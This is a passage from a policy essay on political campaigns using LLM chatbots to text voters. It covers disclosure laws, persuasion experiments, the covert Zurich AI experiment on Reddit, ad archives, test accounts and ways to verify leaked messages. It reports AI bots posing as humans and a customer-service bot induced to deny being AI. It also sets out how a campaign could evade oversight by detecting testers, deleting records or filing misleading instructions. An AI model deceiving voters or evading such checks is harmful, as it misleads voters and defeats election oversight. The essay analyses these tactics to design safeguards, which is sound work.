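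In the first study, people rated different uses of AI. Deceptive uses were the most unpopular overall, and 68% said deepfakes attacking an opponent broke the norms of campaigning. But about 64% said the same of automated interaction, which the researchers classed as an ordinary part of running a campaign. That was the same share as for deceptive robocalls.

This disapproval did not damage the parties. The third study included 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some of whom read that candidates from one party had used AI to deceive voters. Partisans who read this about their own side were more likely to see it as a violation of norms, but they rated their party as highly as before. Opponents and independents didn't lower their ratings either.

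A candidate caught using an incendiary chatbot would probably suffer more than this. Most Americans have had opinions about the two main parties for years, and one short text about some of a party's candidates is unlikely to change them. But people in Hersh and Schaffner's survey heavily punished an unfamiliar candidate for a promise meant for somebody else. Jungherr and colleagues also described deception in general terms, without showing anyone an extreme message.

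The clearest effect was on attitudes to AI itself. In the second study, 38% of people who read about deceptive campaigning supported a complete halt to AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who read nothing about campaigns. A campaign that cares only about winning has little reason to worry about this, because a ban would affect its opponents too.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

The best-known case of covert AI persuasion became a scandal only because the University of Zurich researchers responsible revealed it. They had secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some accounts claimed false identities, including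 those of a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

After the forum's moderators announced the experiment in April 2025, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first told the moderators that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but later said they would not be published. Reddit considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

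This supports the view that a leak can still hurt. The comments did not have to be politically extreme to cause outrage, because people objected to the deception and the lack of consent. A campaign whose chatbot pretended to be human, or invented a personal history to win a voter's trust, could expect similar anger.

The case is much less encouraging about detection. The comments were public for months on a forum with 3.8 million members, yet Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers themselves. Reddit's spam filters had eventually hidden 21 of the 34 accounts, according to a copy of 404 Media's first article on Administrata, but that didn't expose the experiment. Persuasion through private texts should be even harder to discover. A campaign also has no ethics committee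 to answer to and no paper to publish, so it has no similar reason to disclose what it did.

### Records inside the campaign

A campaign's own files may be a bigger danger to it than the people who receive its messages. When a politician speaks privately to a donor, there is no record unless someone makes one, but a chatbot's messages are already in writing, and campaigns want to keep them because the contents are useful.

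An employee who copied those files could reveal thousands of conversations at once, so critics wouldn't have to wait for five strangers to publish similar screenshots. If the files included the chatbot's instructions, they could also show whether the campaign had asked for extreme appeals. If it had, the campaign would find it very hard to blame the model.

Suppose 20 people at the campaign and its vendor can open the files, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them. The chance that at least one does is 18%, more than three times the chance of five independent leaks from 100,000 recipients in the first row of the table. These inputs are also guesses, but they show why staff may still expose a campaign that is careful about its recipients. Employees who write the instructions also know that the extreme messages are deliberate, while a recipient sees only her own conversation.

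Reporters may also be able to question the chatbot after a leak. Tom Carroll of Convos says in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* that anyone who gets one of the firm's texts can reply to the same number for the rest of the campaign and ask anything about it. But a campaign could change the chatbot's instructions as soon as the story appeared, and reporters would then get bland answers.

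A small group that runs a model on its own computer has no vendor with a second copy of its messages and very few people who could leak them. If it deletes its files or keeps no records, the only remaining evidence will be on the recipients' phones.

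## Telling recipients that a message is automated, tailored or paid for

A recipient is unlikely to publish a message unless she sees something wrong with it. Lawmakers can help her by requiring senders to tell her whether the message is automated, tailored or paid for. Such a notice might also make her harder to persuade, which would reduce what a campaign gains from an extreme appeal.

A notice can disclose any of four facts, and laws often require one without the others.

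| Fact disclosed | Invented example | Where the law requires something like it |
|---|---|---|
| A bot is talking | "You are chatting with an automated assistant" | New Jersey, the European Union |
| AI made the content | "AI generated this video" | North Dakota and California, for some images, audio and video |
| The sender used data to choose the recipient | "Our records list you as undecided" | The European Union |
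| Who paid | "Paid for by Friends of Smith" | California, the European Union |

### American rules on bots

NPR reported in July 2026 that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, but the statutes are narrower than NPR's description.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires political content that uses AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human" to carry the words "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE". But the law exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text, so a campaign that uses an LLM to text voters seems to need no disclaimer unless it adds something like a cloned voice or an invented face.

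In the same session, legislators extended a ban on false information in political advertisements to text messages and phone calls, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025). Both laws took effect on August 1, 2025. The ban could apply to a chatbot that invents a crime by an immigrant, but probably not to one that picks a true story about such a crime to make the reader angry.

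California passed its bot law in 2018, well before campaigns could use LLMs. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to influence a vote, but only if the user intends to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content. Anyone who discloses the bot is safe from liability, so campaigns have a good reason to disclose, but no duty to do so in the first message. The law also applies only "online", which *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines as public-facing websites and applications, so it may not cover a text to one person's phone.

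A later bill would have closed most of these gaps. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes a proposal to make every bot identify itself before any interaction and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. To show why the second requirement matters, the committee's analysis cites a customer-service bot from Bland AI that had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but users could easily get it to claim to be human. The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

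New Jersey has had a stricter rule since 2020. The New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 2019, Chapter 486* (2020) requires anyone who uses an online bot to solicit support for a candidate, party or ballot question to disclose the bot at the outset. An earlier draft covered only people who meant to mislead, but a Senate committee removed that condition. Penalties range from $2,500 for a first offense to $10,000 for a third. But the law defines "online" much as California does, so it may not cover ordinary texts either.

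A pending New Jersey bill, A4729, avoids that problem because it applies to any chatbot that uses generative AI to give voters information about an election or a candidate's record, positions or qualifications. The chatbot would have to identify itself before delivering the content, and the notice should be hard for later users to remove, as far as technically feasible, according to *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026). The bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee on May 11, according to LegiList's *A 4729* (2026).

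The bill sets a penalty of $6,000 for a first offense and $12,000 for each later one. The total would depend on what a court counted as an offense. A campaign that held 2,000 conversations without a notice might owe $6,000 if the court counted them all as one offense, or about $24 million if it counted each separately.

### Sponsor notices and the replies they miss

California also makes campaigns say who is behind a text. A candidate's committee that sends mass texts must include "Paid for by" or a phrase such as "with Jones for Assembly", according to *Political Advertising Disclosures* (2025), a guide from the FPPC, the state's campaign finance regulator. If several texts go back and forth on the same day, only the first one that supports or opposes a candidate needs the notice. The guide lists an AI label for radio, television and social media ads with realistic AI-made images, audio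 or video, but none for texts.

The underlying statute leaves a larger gap. Its definition of an advertisement excludes any reply to a message that the recipient sent to the same phone number, as the copy in Legalfina's *Section § 84501* shows. This exception makes sense when a person asks where to vote, but it also means that a campaign has to identify itself in the opening text, which is usually bland, and not in the chatbot's replies, where an incendiary appeal is most likely to appear.

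### European rules

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that develop or deploy AI may have to tell people when they are interacting with it and when it has generated content, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. The article has applied since August 2, 2026, regardless of a system's risk classification, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the rules on marking AI-generated content.

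European legislators postponed other parts of the Act in July but kept the August date for these duties, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* divides the article into four obligations, which cover interactive AI, synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric data. None of them is specifically about politics. A separate law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, also requires notices about who sponsored an ad and whether the sponsor targeted it, and it creates duties to archive ads.

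### What people do when they know a message comes from AI

Telling people that a message comes from a bot could make it more persuasive. Louise Lu, Adam Duhachek and Zakary Tormala ran four experiments in which people read an argument against their own view on a policy. Everyone in an experiment read the same argument, but some believed a person had written it and others believed AI had. Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that people were more receptive when they thought the argument came from AI. They were also more willing to share such arguments and look for more of them, and they felt less animosity toward the other side.

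Tormala's explanation is that people think AI is not trying to persuade them, is not inherently biased and knows a great deal. A voter who believes this about a campaign's chatbot is wrong about its intent and its bias, so a notice saying only that she is talking to a bot could lead her to trust it more than she should.

The effect may be weaker in a real campaign. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, people trusted an organization less when its outreach used AI. A voter might well consider an AI's arguments fairly and still think less of the campaign using it. She would also usually know which campaign sent the message, and a text from "Chris Taylor's AI assistant" doesn't look neutral.

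### Warnings about persuasion

Telling people that an AI may be trying to persuade them works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasize one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

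Participants then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with an LLM instructed to change their views. In the first study, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, and some participants also learned which side it would argue for.

Across both studies, warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Learning which side the LLM would take made no significant difference. Participants' general trust in AI didn't fall significantly, so the warnings seem to have made them careful about the conversation but not more distrustful of AI in general.

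Orchinik and Rand's figure of "roughly one-half" may overstate how much the warning reduced persuasion. The average reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. The two estimates presumably differ because they give different weight to topics on which the LLM was more or less persuasive. The warning is easy to add, but by either estimate it left much of the LLM's persuasive effect in place.

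DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a more partisan warning. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one subject, such as rent control or trade deficits. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources on the other party's side. A stronger version of this warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change each participant's mind over three rounds of messages.

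| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view, on a 0 to 4 scale | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| ChatGPT favors the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with the material about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

Among participants who saw no warning, 34% gave up the mistaken view completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more in their conversations, which may explain the difference. There was little sign that they simply dismissed what ChatGPT told them.

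Another group read that ChatGPT had biases in no particular direction and that AI companies were trying to correct them. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this message did. A vague statement that an AI may be imperfect probably does little, especially if it comes with reassurance. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, but it raised the possibility that somebody had told the AI to manipulate the reader.

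Both experiments also show a drawback of warnings. In the second, ChatGPT was correcting mistakes, so the warnings made people less likely to accept accurate information. A campaign could exploit this by telling its supporters to distrust any chatbot that disputes its claims.

### Why supporters may get less protection

These results are mostly about changing people's minds. Orchinik and Rand had the LLM argue against each participant's position unless that position was near the middle of the scale, and DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who held the view that ChatGPT would attack. In the strategic extremism model, by contrast, a party gains by telling its supporters what they already want to hear.

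Warnings may do much less for those supporters. A voter has a reason to argue with a bot if she learns that it favors the other party, but she may relax if she learns that it works for a candidate she likes. Robb Willer's experiments, which Walsh also describes, found that AI-written messages had their strongest effects on people who already supported the policy. Participants didn't know who had written the messages, so the experiments can't show whether a notice would have helped, but they suggest that supporters need protection too.

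Notices should work better on voters a campaign is trying to win over, such as the racially resentful liberals in Wetts and Willer's research, but they won't remove the whole persuasive effect. Participants in Lin and colleagues' American experiment knew what the chatbot was trying to do, and it still shifted their views. The earlier estimate of 50 votes from 2,000 long conversations therefore already accounts for people knowing the chatbot's aim.

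It also matters who writes the warning. The researchers wrote theirs to be clear and excluded people who failed attention checks. A campaign has an incentive to make its notice short and friendly, and many recipients will skim it. Legislators can prescribe the wording, as North Dakota did for AI impersonations.

People may also forget a notice during a long exchange. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that some people talk to the firm's agent "for hours". Another pending New Jersey bill would make AI companions repeat their notice every three hours, but A4729 has no such requirement for election chatbots.

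### Telling people why a campaign chose them

A targeting notice is most useful when the sender makes all its choices before the message goes out. An advertiser that picks married suburban mothers from a database can say so. In a chatbot conversation, the most important information for tailoring may be something the voter wrote two minutes earlier. The campaign can disclose in an opening notice that its records list her as undecided, but it doesn't yet know that the chatbot will bring up deportation because she complained about immigrants.

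Personal information barely made the chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments more persuasive, so a notice that a message is tailored would have little added persuasion to remove. A voter who learned that a campaign had used her age and party might still object to the loss of privacy.

The sentence "This assistant may tell other voters something different" might help more. A voter who assumes that everybody gets the same promise would learn that they may not, and would have a reason to ask why the candidate won't make it in public. None of the American rules described above requires a sentence like this.

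### Notices and backlash

A notice can make a recipient more careful without causing any backlash, because nobody outside the conversation sees it. If the campaign asks screening questions, it has also picked recipients who seemed unlikely to object. Such a recipient might learn that she is talking to a bot, that her own party is paying for it and that it adapts to her answers, and still be glad to get the message.

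Sponsor notices are more useful once somebody leaks a message, because they help people trace it. Stefanie Party, who lives in Cleveland and gets as many as five political texts a day, told NPR, "You really can't tell who they're coming from." A reporter can start from the committee's name in a screenshot. Many outside groups in California must also list up to three top funders who have given at least $50,000. Such a rule would make it harder for a group to hide behind a misleading label, as the Musk-backed group did in Wisconsin.

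A recipient who screenshots only the worst reply may leave out the opening text, the only message that has to name the sponsor. Requiring the sponsor's name on every reply would fix this, but it wouldn't prove that a screenshot was real, since anyone who can fake a text can also fake the name in it.

Bot notices might also lead more people to publish the messages they receive. Most Americans in Jungherr and colleagues' survey disapproved of automated interaction, so recipients of an offensive message could have a second reason to complain if they learned that a bot wrote it. If a notice doubled the rate at which hostile recipients publish, the chance of a leak from the 2,000 long conversations in the earlier example would rise from 4% to about 8%.

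The notice could also help the campaign screen out people who dislike bots, since they may stop replying as soon as they see it, before the chatbot has written anything extreme. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly and thinks it unethical to talk to voters with generative AI, told NPR that a disclaimer makes the practice "a lot better" but "defeats the purpose".

Disclosure may also soften the reaction to a leak. Much of the anger at the Zurich researchers' Reddit experiment was about AI accounts that posed as people. A campaign that disclosed in the first message that it was using a bot could not be accused of that, and would have to defend only what the bot wrote.

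Disclosure depends on senders obeying the law. A group that runs its own model and wants to stay hidden can leave the notice out. If voters get used to seeing notices on automated texts, they may assume a person wrote an unlabeled one.

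## Letting outsiders see what was sent: public archives, test accounts, recipients' reports and provider logs

A notice reaches only the recipient, so public backlash also depends on objectors being able to see the message, preferably before people vote and with good evidence of who sent it. Platforms or campaigns could put messages in a public archive, researchers could pose as voters, recipients could share what they receive, and AI companies could search their own records.

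### How ad archives work

An ad archive is a public, searchable collection of political advertisements that identifies their sponsors. Google, Facebook and Twitter each created one in 2018, according to *Platform ad archives* (Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues, 2019). On Facebook, a political advertiser must confirm its identity, declare that an ad is political and name who paid for it. Facebook then keeps the ad in its archive for seven years, with rough figures for its cost and audience. The archive breaks the audience down by region, age and gender, but contains little about how the advertiser chose that audience.

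A rival or a reporter can therefore find an ad that the advertiser never meant them to see. Researchers searched newspapers and magazines published in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands between May 2018 and August 2020 for mentions of Facebook's archive. They found 203 articles, but 118 only described the archive. Of the 85 that used its data, 35 alleged wrongdoing, usually a misleading ad or a buyer hiding behind another name. The search left out online-only outlets, some of which used the archive often.

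Archiving an ad doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at it. Two of the 12 journalists the researchers interviewed checked the archive every morning, at least during elections, while others waited for a tip. Eric van den Berg, a Dutch journalist, thought what the governing VVD party did on Facebook would shock Parliament if reporters wrote about it.

Archives also miss political ads that advertisers don't declare. For *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers between July 2020 and February 2021. Facebook was supposed to catch undeclared political ads. It flagged about 73,000 ads after they started running, but an estimated 55% of those weren't political. It missed another 116,963 from clearly political advertisers, so it caught only about 22% of the undeclared political ads that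 the researchers could identify. In some countries, the rate of missed ads was up to 53 times as high as in the United States.

An undeclared ad that Facebook misses disappears from the archive once it stops running. If Facebook catches the ad, the archive keeps a copy but never shows who paid for it.

The missed ads equaled less than 3% of the 4.2 million political ads in the data, so the archive held most of what these advertisers ran. But senders with something to hide have the most reason not to declare their ads.

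### Europe's archive and the companies that left

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires the largest platforms to make every political ad available through a European repository from the moment they publish it. Smaller online publishers have 72 hours to do so. Each ad stays in the repository for seven years after it last runs.

Journalists, researchers, election observers and rival politicians can also ask an advertising firm for its records of an ad. The firm has up to a month to answer, so those who ask in the last weeks of a campaign may not get an answer until after the vote. In the final month before the vote, larger firms must answer national authorities within 48 hours.

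The regulation has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, but the repository has taken longer. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818* set out the technical format in April 2026 and left the launch date to be announced later. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, had warned that vague timing in the draft plan could lead to indefinite delays. Enforcement has also been uneven. Liberties found that Hungary's government had not named an authority to enforce the regulation by January 2026.

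Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the European Union, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Both cited legal uncertainty about the new rules.

An ad archive doesn't show what campaigns send by other means. Instead of running ads, they can pay influencers, whose posts don't have to go into the repository, or send private messages. The regulation may therefore have moved some campaigning out of public view, although a campaign that wants a large audience still has good reasons to post publicly.

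### Whether a generated conversation counts as an advertisement

The regulation defines political advertising broadly enough to include a chatbot's replies. It covers preparing or delivering a message "by any means" on behalf of a political actor, whether for payment or in-house. But most of the transparency rules apply only when somebody provides advertising as a service. The preamble exempts electronic messages and phone calls that involve no such service, and it subjects in-house work only to the rules on targeting.

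Whether a campaign owes a label, notice or archive entry therefore depends on who runs the chatbot. A campaign that hires a firm like Convos is probably buying an advertising service, because the firm helps write and deliver the messages. A campaign that runs a model itself would probably owe none of these disclosures. A draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a candidate who writes and posts on her own social media doesn't have to make them. Liberties (2025) complained that the draft's wording on in-house messages was unclear.

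Even when a vendor is involved, the repository suits fixed ads better than conversations. Its format identifies an ad by details such as its text, a transcript, a media file or a code from the publisher. Counting each reply as a separate ad would turn 20,000 conversations with five replies each into 100,000 entries, many of which would make little sense without the voter's question. A single entry for the whole chatbot could leave out what it told voters.

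The targeting rules may matter more. They forbid profiling for online political advertising that uses sensitive data, including a person's political opinions. They also apply to in-house work. A chatbot that screens voters by their views on immigration could well break this rule, though a court would first have to agree that the exchange was online advertising and that the screening was profiling.

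Campaigns must also keep records of their targeting and give journalists and researchers the details on request. Those records describe the audience but not what the chatbot wrote to it.

### What an archive of conversations could hold

A chatbot has no finished advertisement to archive, but a campaign could file the things that shape its replies, together with some of the results:

- the instructions to the model, with the date of every change
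- the documents the model draws on
- the rules for choosing whom to contact and which messages to send them
- a sample of conversations, without names or other identifying details

The chatbot's instructions would be the most useful, because one short document can explain thousands of conversations. If the chatbot was instructed to promise mass deportation only to angry voters, anyone who read the instructions would understand the scheme.

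Instructions can also be much milder than the messages they produce. For *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, LaChapelle and Tucker (2023) asked ChatGPT to write an ad for an invented candidate, and the ad promised cheaper prescription drugs, which they hadn't mentioned. They warn that a campaign may not know every claim its AI-generated ads make. A system that learns from replies or donations, like the imaginary Clogger, could start sending extreme messages without being told to. A dishonest campaign could also train a model to make extreme appeals and then file harmless instructions.

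A sample of conversations would help to catch this if someone other than the campaign picks it. Suppose a campaign holds 2,000 long conversations and 20 of them contain an extreme appeal. Inspectors who read a random tenth have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only two conversations are extreme, the chance falls to 19%, and inspectors would need to read more than three-quarters of the conversations to raise it to 95%. An inspector with access to all the records could have an LLM search them first and then read the suspicious ones.

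The campaign might delete the worst conversations before anyone inspects the records. To make this harder, a vendor could publish a cryptographic hash of its records every night. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one word of the file changes the code, so inspectors could detect later edits or deletions. The vendor could still leave a conversation out from the start, but a voter with a copy on her phone could show that it was missing.

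Removing names doesn't always protect voters' privacy, because a woman who tells a chatbot about her son's overdose may be easy to recognize in a small town. One solution is to publish the chatbot's instructions and a few edited exchanges, and show complete transcripts only to approved researchers. The European regulation already lets vetted researchers request advertising records.

Campaigns would also object that publishing their messages would let rivals copy their strategy. Lawmakers could allow a delay, but if it lasts past election day, people who object to the messages will see them too late to vote against the sender.

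### Compelled speech and the cost of filing

In the United States, a filing law would face a First Amendment challenge. A 2018 Maryland law required websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish the buyer and price of each political ad. The sites also had to keep a copy of the ad and a description of its audience for state officials to inspect. Newspapers sued, and in *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled in their favor.

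The court objected that the law singled out political speech and forced newspapers to publish statements they hadn't chosen to make. It was especially concerned that the duty fell on websites rather than campaigns. Campaigns want to win, so they will usually keep advertising despite the paperwork. But websites carry ads to make money and can easily replace political ones, so the court expected many owners to question whether political ads were worth the trouble. Google had already stopped taking political ads in Maryland because of the law.

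The newspapers didn't challenge the duties that Maryland placed on the people who bought the ads. A law requiring campaigns to file their chatbots' instructions would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that put the duty on phone companies or AI companies.

A court might still strike down such a law. Even under the more lenient of two possible tests, a state must show a substantial relation between the information it demands and an important public interest. Maryland wanted to stop foreign interference, but Russian operatives had mostly used unpaid posts, which its law didn't cover. A filing law could have a similar weakness, since the senders most likely to inflame people may be the least likely to file. The court also worried that Maryland's demands for information had no clear limit, and a chatbot's instructions reveal much more about a campaign's strategy than the campaign's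 name and spending do.

The decision applied only to the newspapers that sued. The Brennan Center, which supported Maryland, argued that the law should face the same test as other campaign disclosure rules.

Filing might also burden small campaigns. LaChapelle and Tucker point out that cheap AI tools help them compete with richer opponents, and a lot of paperwork would reduce that benefit. But texting products such as IONCandidate already save every conversation, so a vendor could export most of the material automatically. Lawmakers could require every campaign to file its instructions and only larger ones to supply conversations. A complete exemption for small campaigns would be harder to defend, because a few hundred votes can decide a local race.

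### Talking to the chatbot under a false identity

Researchers can pose as voters to see a campaign's messages without waiting for it to file anything. Before the 2020 American election, a Princeton team signed up for the mailing lists of about 3,000 campaigns and political groups and received some 300,000 emails. Chatbots are harder to study this way because they may behave differently with each person, so researchers need to know how many conversations are enough.

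Suppose a chatbot makes an extreme appeal in 5% of its conversations with one type of voter, who makes up 2% of the public, and never does so with anyone else. A tester who poses as a random member of the public has a 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% chance of getting an extreme appeal. If p is the chance in one conversation, the chance of at least one extreme appeal in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table shows how many conversations testers need for a 95% chance of success. Five extreme appeals would be better evidence of a pattern than one.

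| Whom the testers pose as | To get at least one extreme appeal | To get at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | About 3,000 conversations | About 9,150 |
| Five types of voter, one of them the right type | 295 | About 900 |
| The right type only | 59 | About 180 |

Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments lasted nine minutes on average. At that length, 3,000 conversations would take 450 hours, and 59 would take about nine hours. Testers could also have an LLM play the voters.

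The saving depends entirely on guessing the right type of voter. If testers divided the public into 50 types of equal size and held 59 conversations posing as each type, they would need 2,950 conversations, which is hardly better than choosing at random. Leaks and filed targeting rules would therefore make testing much more efficient, because testers could use them to decide which types to pose as first.

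Finding no extreme appeals in tests is weak evidence that a chatbot is harmless. If it makes them in only 1% of its conversations with the right type of voter, 59 tests will miss them more than half the time.

Testers also need the chatbot to talk to them, but a researcher's new phone number won't be in a campaign's voter file. Real voters could volunteer to follow a script when a campaign texts them, or write back later to the same number.

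A campaign that suspects it is being tested might detect the testers and treat them differently. Reporters revealed in 2017 that Uber had used software called Greyball to identify city officials investigating it and show them a fake version of its app. A campaign could have its chatbot send only bland messages to any phone number that wasn't in its voter file. Volunteers who are real voters would be harder to spot than researchers with new phones.

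Campaigns will say that testers provoked the chatbot, and sometimes they'll be right. Testers can reduce this problem by writing their scripts in advance and publishing complete transcripts. They can also run the same script twice, changing only one answer. If a voter who complains about immigration gets a promise of mass deportation, and one who complains about taxes gets a promise of moderation, the campaign will find it hard to blame the tester. Repeating the comparison many times would be better still, since an LLM can give different replies to the same words.

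### Asking recipients to share messages

Real recipients can report messages in two main ways. A tip line relies on people who notice something wrong and decide to report it. In data donation, volunteers agree beforehand to share their messages with researchers. Software usually collects these messages automatically, as did the browser extension that exposed the Free Democrats' contradictory ads.

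Donation programs have a big advantage over tip lines when a campaign screens its audience. A supporter who enjoys an extreme message has no reason to report it. If she joined a donation program months earlier because she was curious about political advertising, researchers would still get the message.

Researchers would need many volunteers to see rare conversations. Suppose one voter in 1,000 shares what they receive. If a campaign sends a generated message to 100,000 people, researchers can expect to see about 100 versions, enough to compare what different voters got. But if the campaign holds 2,000 long conversations, researchers can expect to see only two. If 20 of the 2,000 are extreme, the chance that researchers see at least one of those 20 is about 2%. People who volunteer may also differ from the voters a campaign wants to inflame.

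Donors take some risk with their own privacy, and the software must not collect messages from their friends, so it could accept only texts from numbers that campaigns use. Technology companies can also block collection. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers, including two who worked on the Le Pochat audit, who collected ads through volunteers' browsers. iPhones don't let ordinary apps read text messages, so many volunteers would have to forward theirs by hand.

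### Proving that a message is real

A politician can call a volunteer's screenshot a fake, just as he can with any other leak. Message franking makes this harder on encrypted services, where the platform itself can't read what people send. Facebook introduced it for encrypted Messenger chats in 2016 so that users could report abuse. It works in five steps:

1. The sender's app picks a random key and uses it to compute a short code from the message. The code reveals nothing about the words, but the sender can't later find different words that match it.
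2. The app encrypts the message and the key together, then sends them to the platform with the code.
3. The platform can't read the message. It combines the code with the time and the accounts of the sender and recipient, and uses its own secret key to stamp them. It then passes everything on.
4. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that it matches the code. If it doesn't match, the app rejects the message, so the sender can't avoid the system by attaching a false code.
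5. If the recipient reports the message, her app sends the platform the words, the sender's random key, the code and the stamp. The platform checks that they all match. If they do, that account sent those words.

Only the platform has the secret key needed to check the stamp, so a journalist would have to rely on the platform to confirm the message. Franking was designed for abuse reports, not for the press. Franking also identifies an account, which may belong to a group nobody has heard of. A report, like a screenshot, can leave out the messages that provoked a reply.

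Signed email is easier for outsiders to verify. Many mail servers add a digital signature to each message they send and publish a key that anyone can use to check the signature. In 2016 people used these signatures to authenticate leaked emails from the account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. The signature ties the message to a domain, such as a campaign's own, but doesn't show which person wrote it. Servers also change their keys, so someone has to keep the old ones to check older messages.

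This openness reduces privacy, because anyone who steals a person's signed emails can prove publicly that they are real. Franking lets a recipient prove to the platform that a message is real without giving everyone else that proof.

Campaigns mostly use ordinary text messages, which have neither protection. Phone companies' records can show that one number texted another, but usually not the message's contents. But American carriers require organizations that send mass texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register, which can help link a number to a campaign.

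Lawmakers could require texting vendors to confirm, whenever a recipient asks, whether the recipient's copy of a conversation matches the vendor's records. This would need no new technology, since vendors already have the conversations. Only someone who took part in a conversation could ask about it. The rule wouldn't work with a vendor that lies or keeps no records, but it would make it much riskier for an ordinary campaign to call a genuine screenshot fake.

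### What AI companies can see

When a campaign uses a commercial model, every message passes through the AI company's computers, so the company can detect extreme messages that no recipient would report. How well it can act on them depends on its rules, its monitoring and what it knows about the customer.

AI companies' rules on political use have varied. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had banned campaign content in general, but from September 2025 it prohibited only uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters for a campaign. Campaigns still used LLMs to text voters in 2026, so their vendors may use models with looser rules, or the AI companies may not enforce their rules strictly.

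Companies have caught some political misuse. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for president, but only after The Washington Post reported on it. That May OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none of which seemed to have gained a large audience by using its models. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media. The service also used Claude to decide when the accounts should comment on or like other people's posts.

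These cases show that companies can find organized deception in their logs, but the deception involved a public chatbot and accounts on public social media, where outsiders had at least some chance of noticing it. A campaign that privately makes extreme promises under its own name might not break any rule against fake accounts or deception. The company might also see only the texting vendor's account and not know which campaign was responsible for a message.

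Searching for rare messages also produces many false alarms. Suppose a company checks a million campaign conversations, of which 1,000 are extreme. If its software catches 90% of the extreme ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 900 extreme conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be extreme, and employees would have to read thousands of voters' private exchanges to find them.

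Even a company that finds extreme messages may not tell the public. It could close the account quietly or wait months for its next misuse report, which may include only a few examples. A law that forced it to publish more would put the duty on a third party, as Maryland's law did. Many people would also dislike having AI companies decide which campaign messages are too extreme. It would be safer for companies to preserve the records and give them to an election authority or court with a legal basis to ask for them.

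A group that runs a model on its own computers leaves no company logs, and if it is abroad or hides its identity, it can ignore filing laws too. Test accounts, data donation and tips can still expose its messages, because they collect what voters receive. Tracing those messages to the group may require financial records or ordinary journalism.

| Method | Can objectors see the message? | In time for the vote? | Proof of who sent it | Main weakness |
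|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad archive | Yes, if it is a fixed ad that the sender declared | Usually, within hours or days | Good for declared ads | Omits most private conversations |
| Filed instructions and sample conversations | Partly | Only if the law sets a short deadline | Good if inspectors can check the records | Dishonest senders can file misleading material or nothing |
| Test accounts | Yes, if testers pose as the right type of voter | Yes, if testing starts early | Moderate, since the sender may dispute it | Rare appeals are hard to find, and senders may spot testers |
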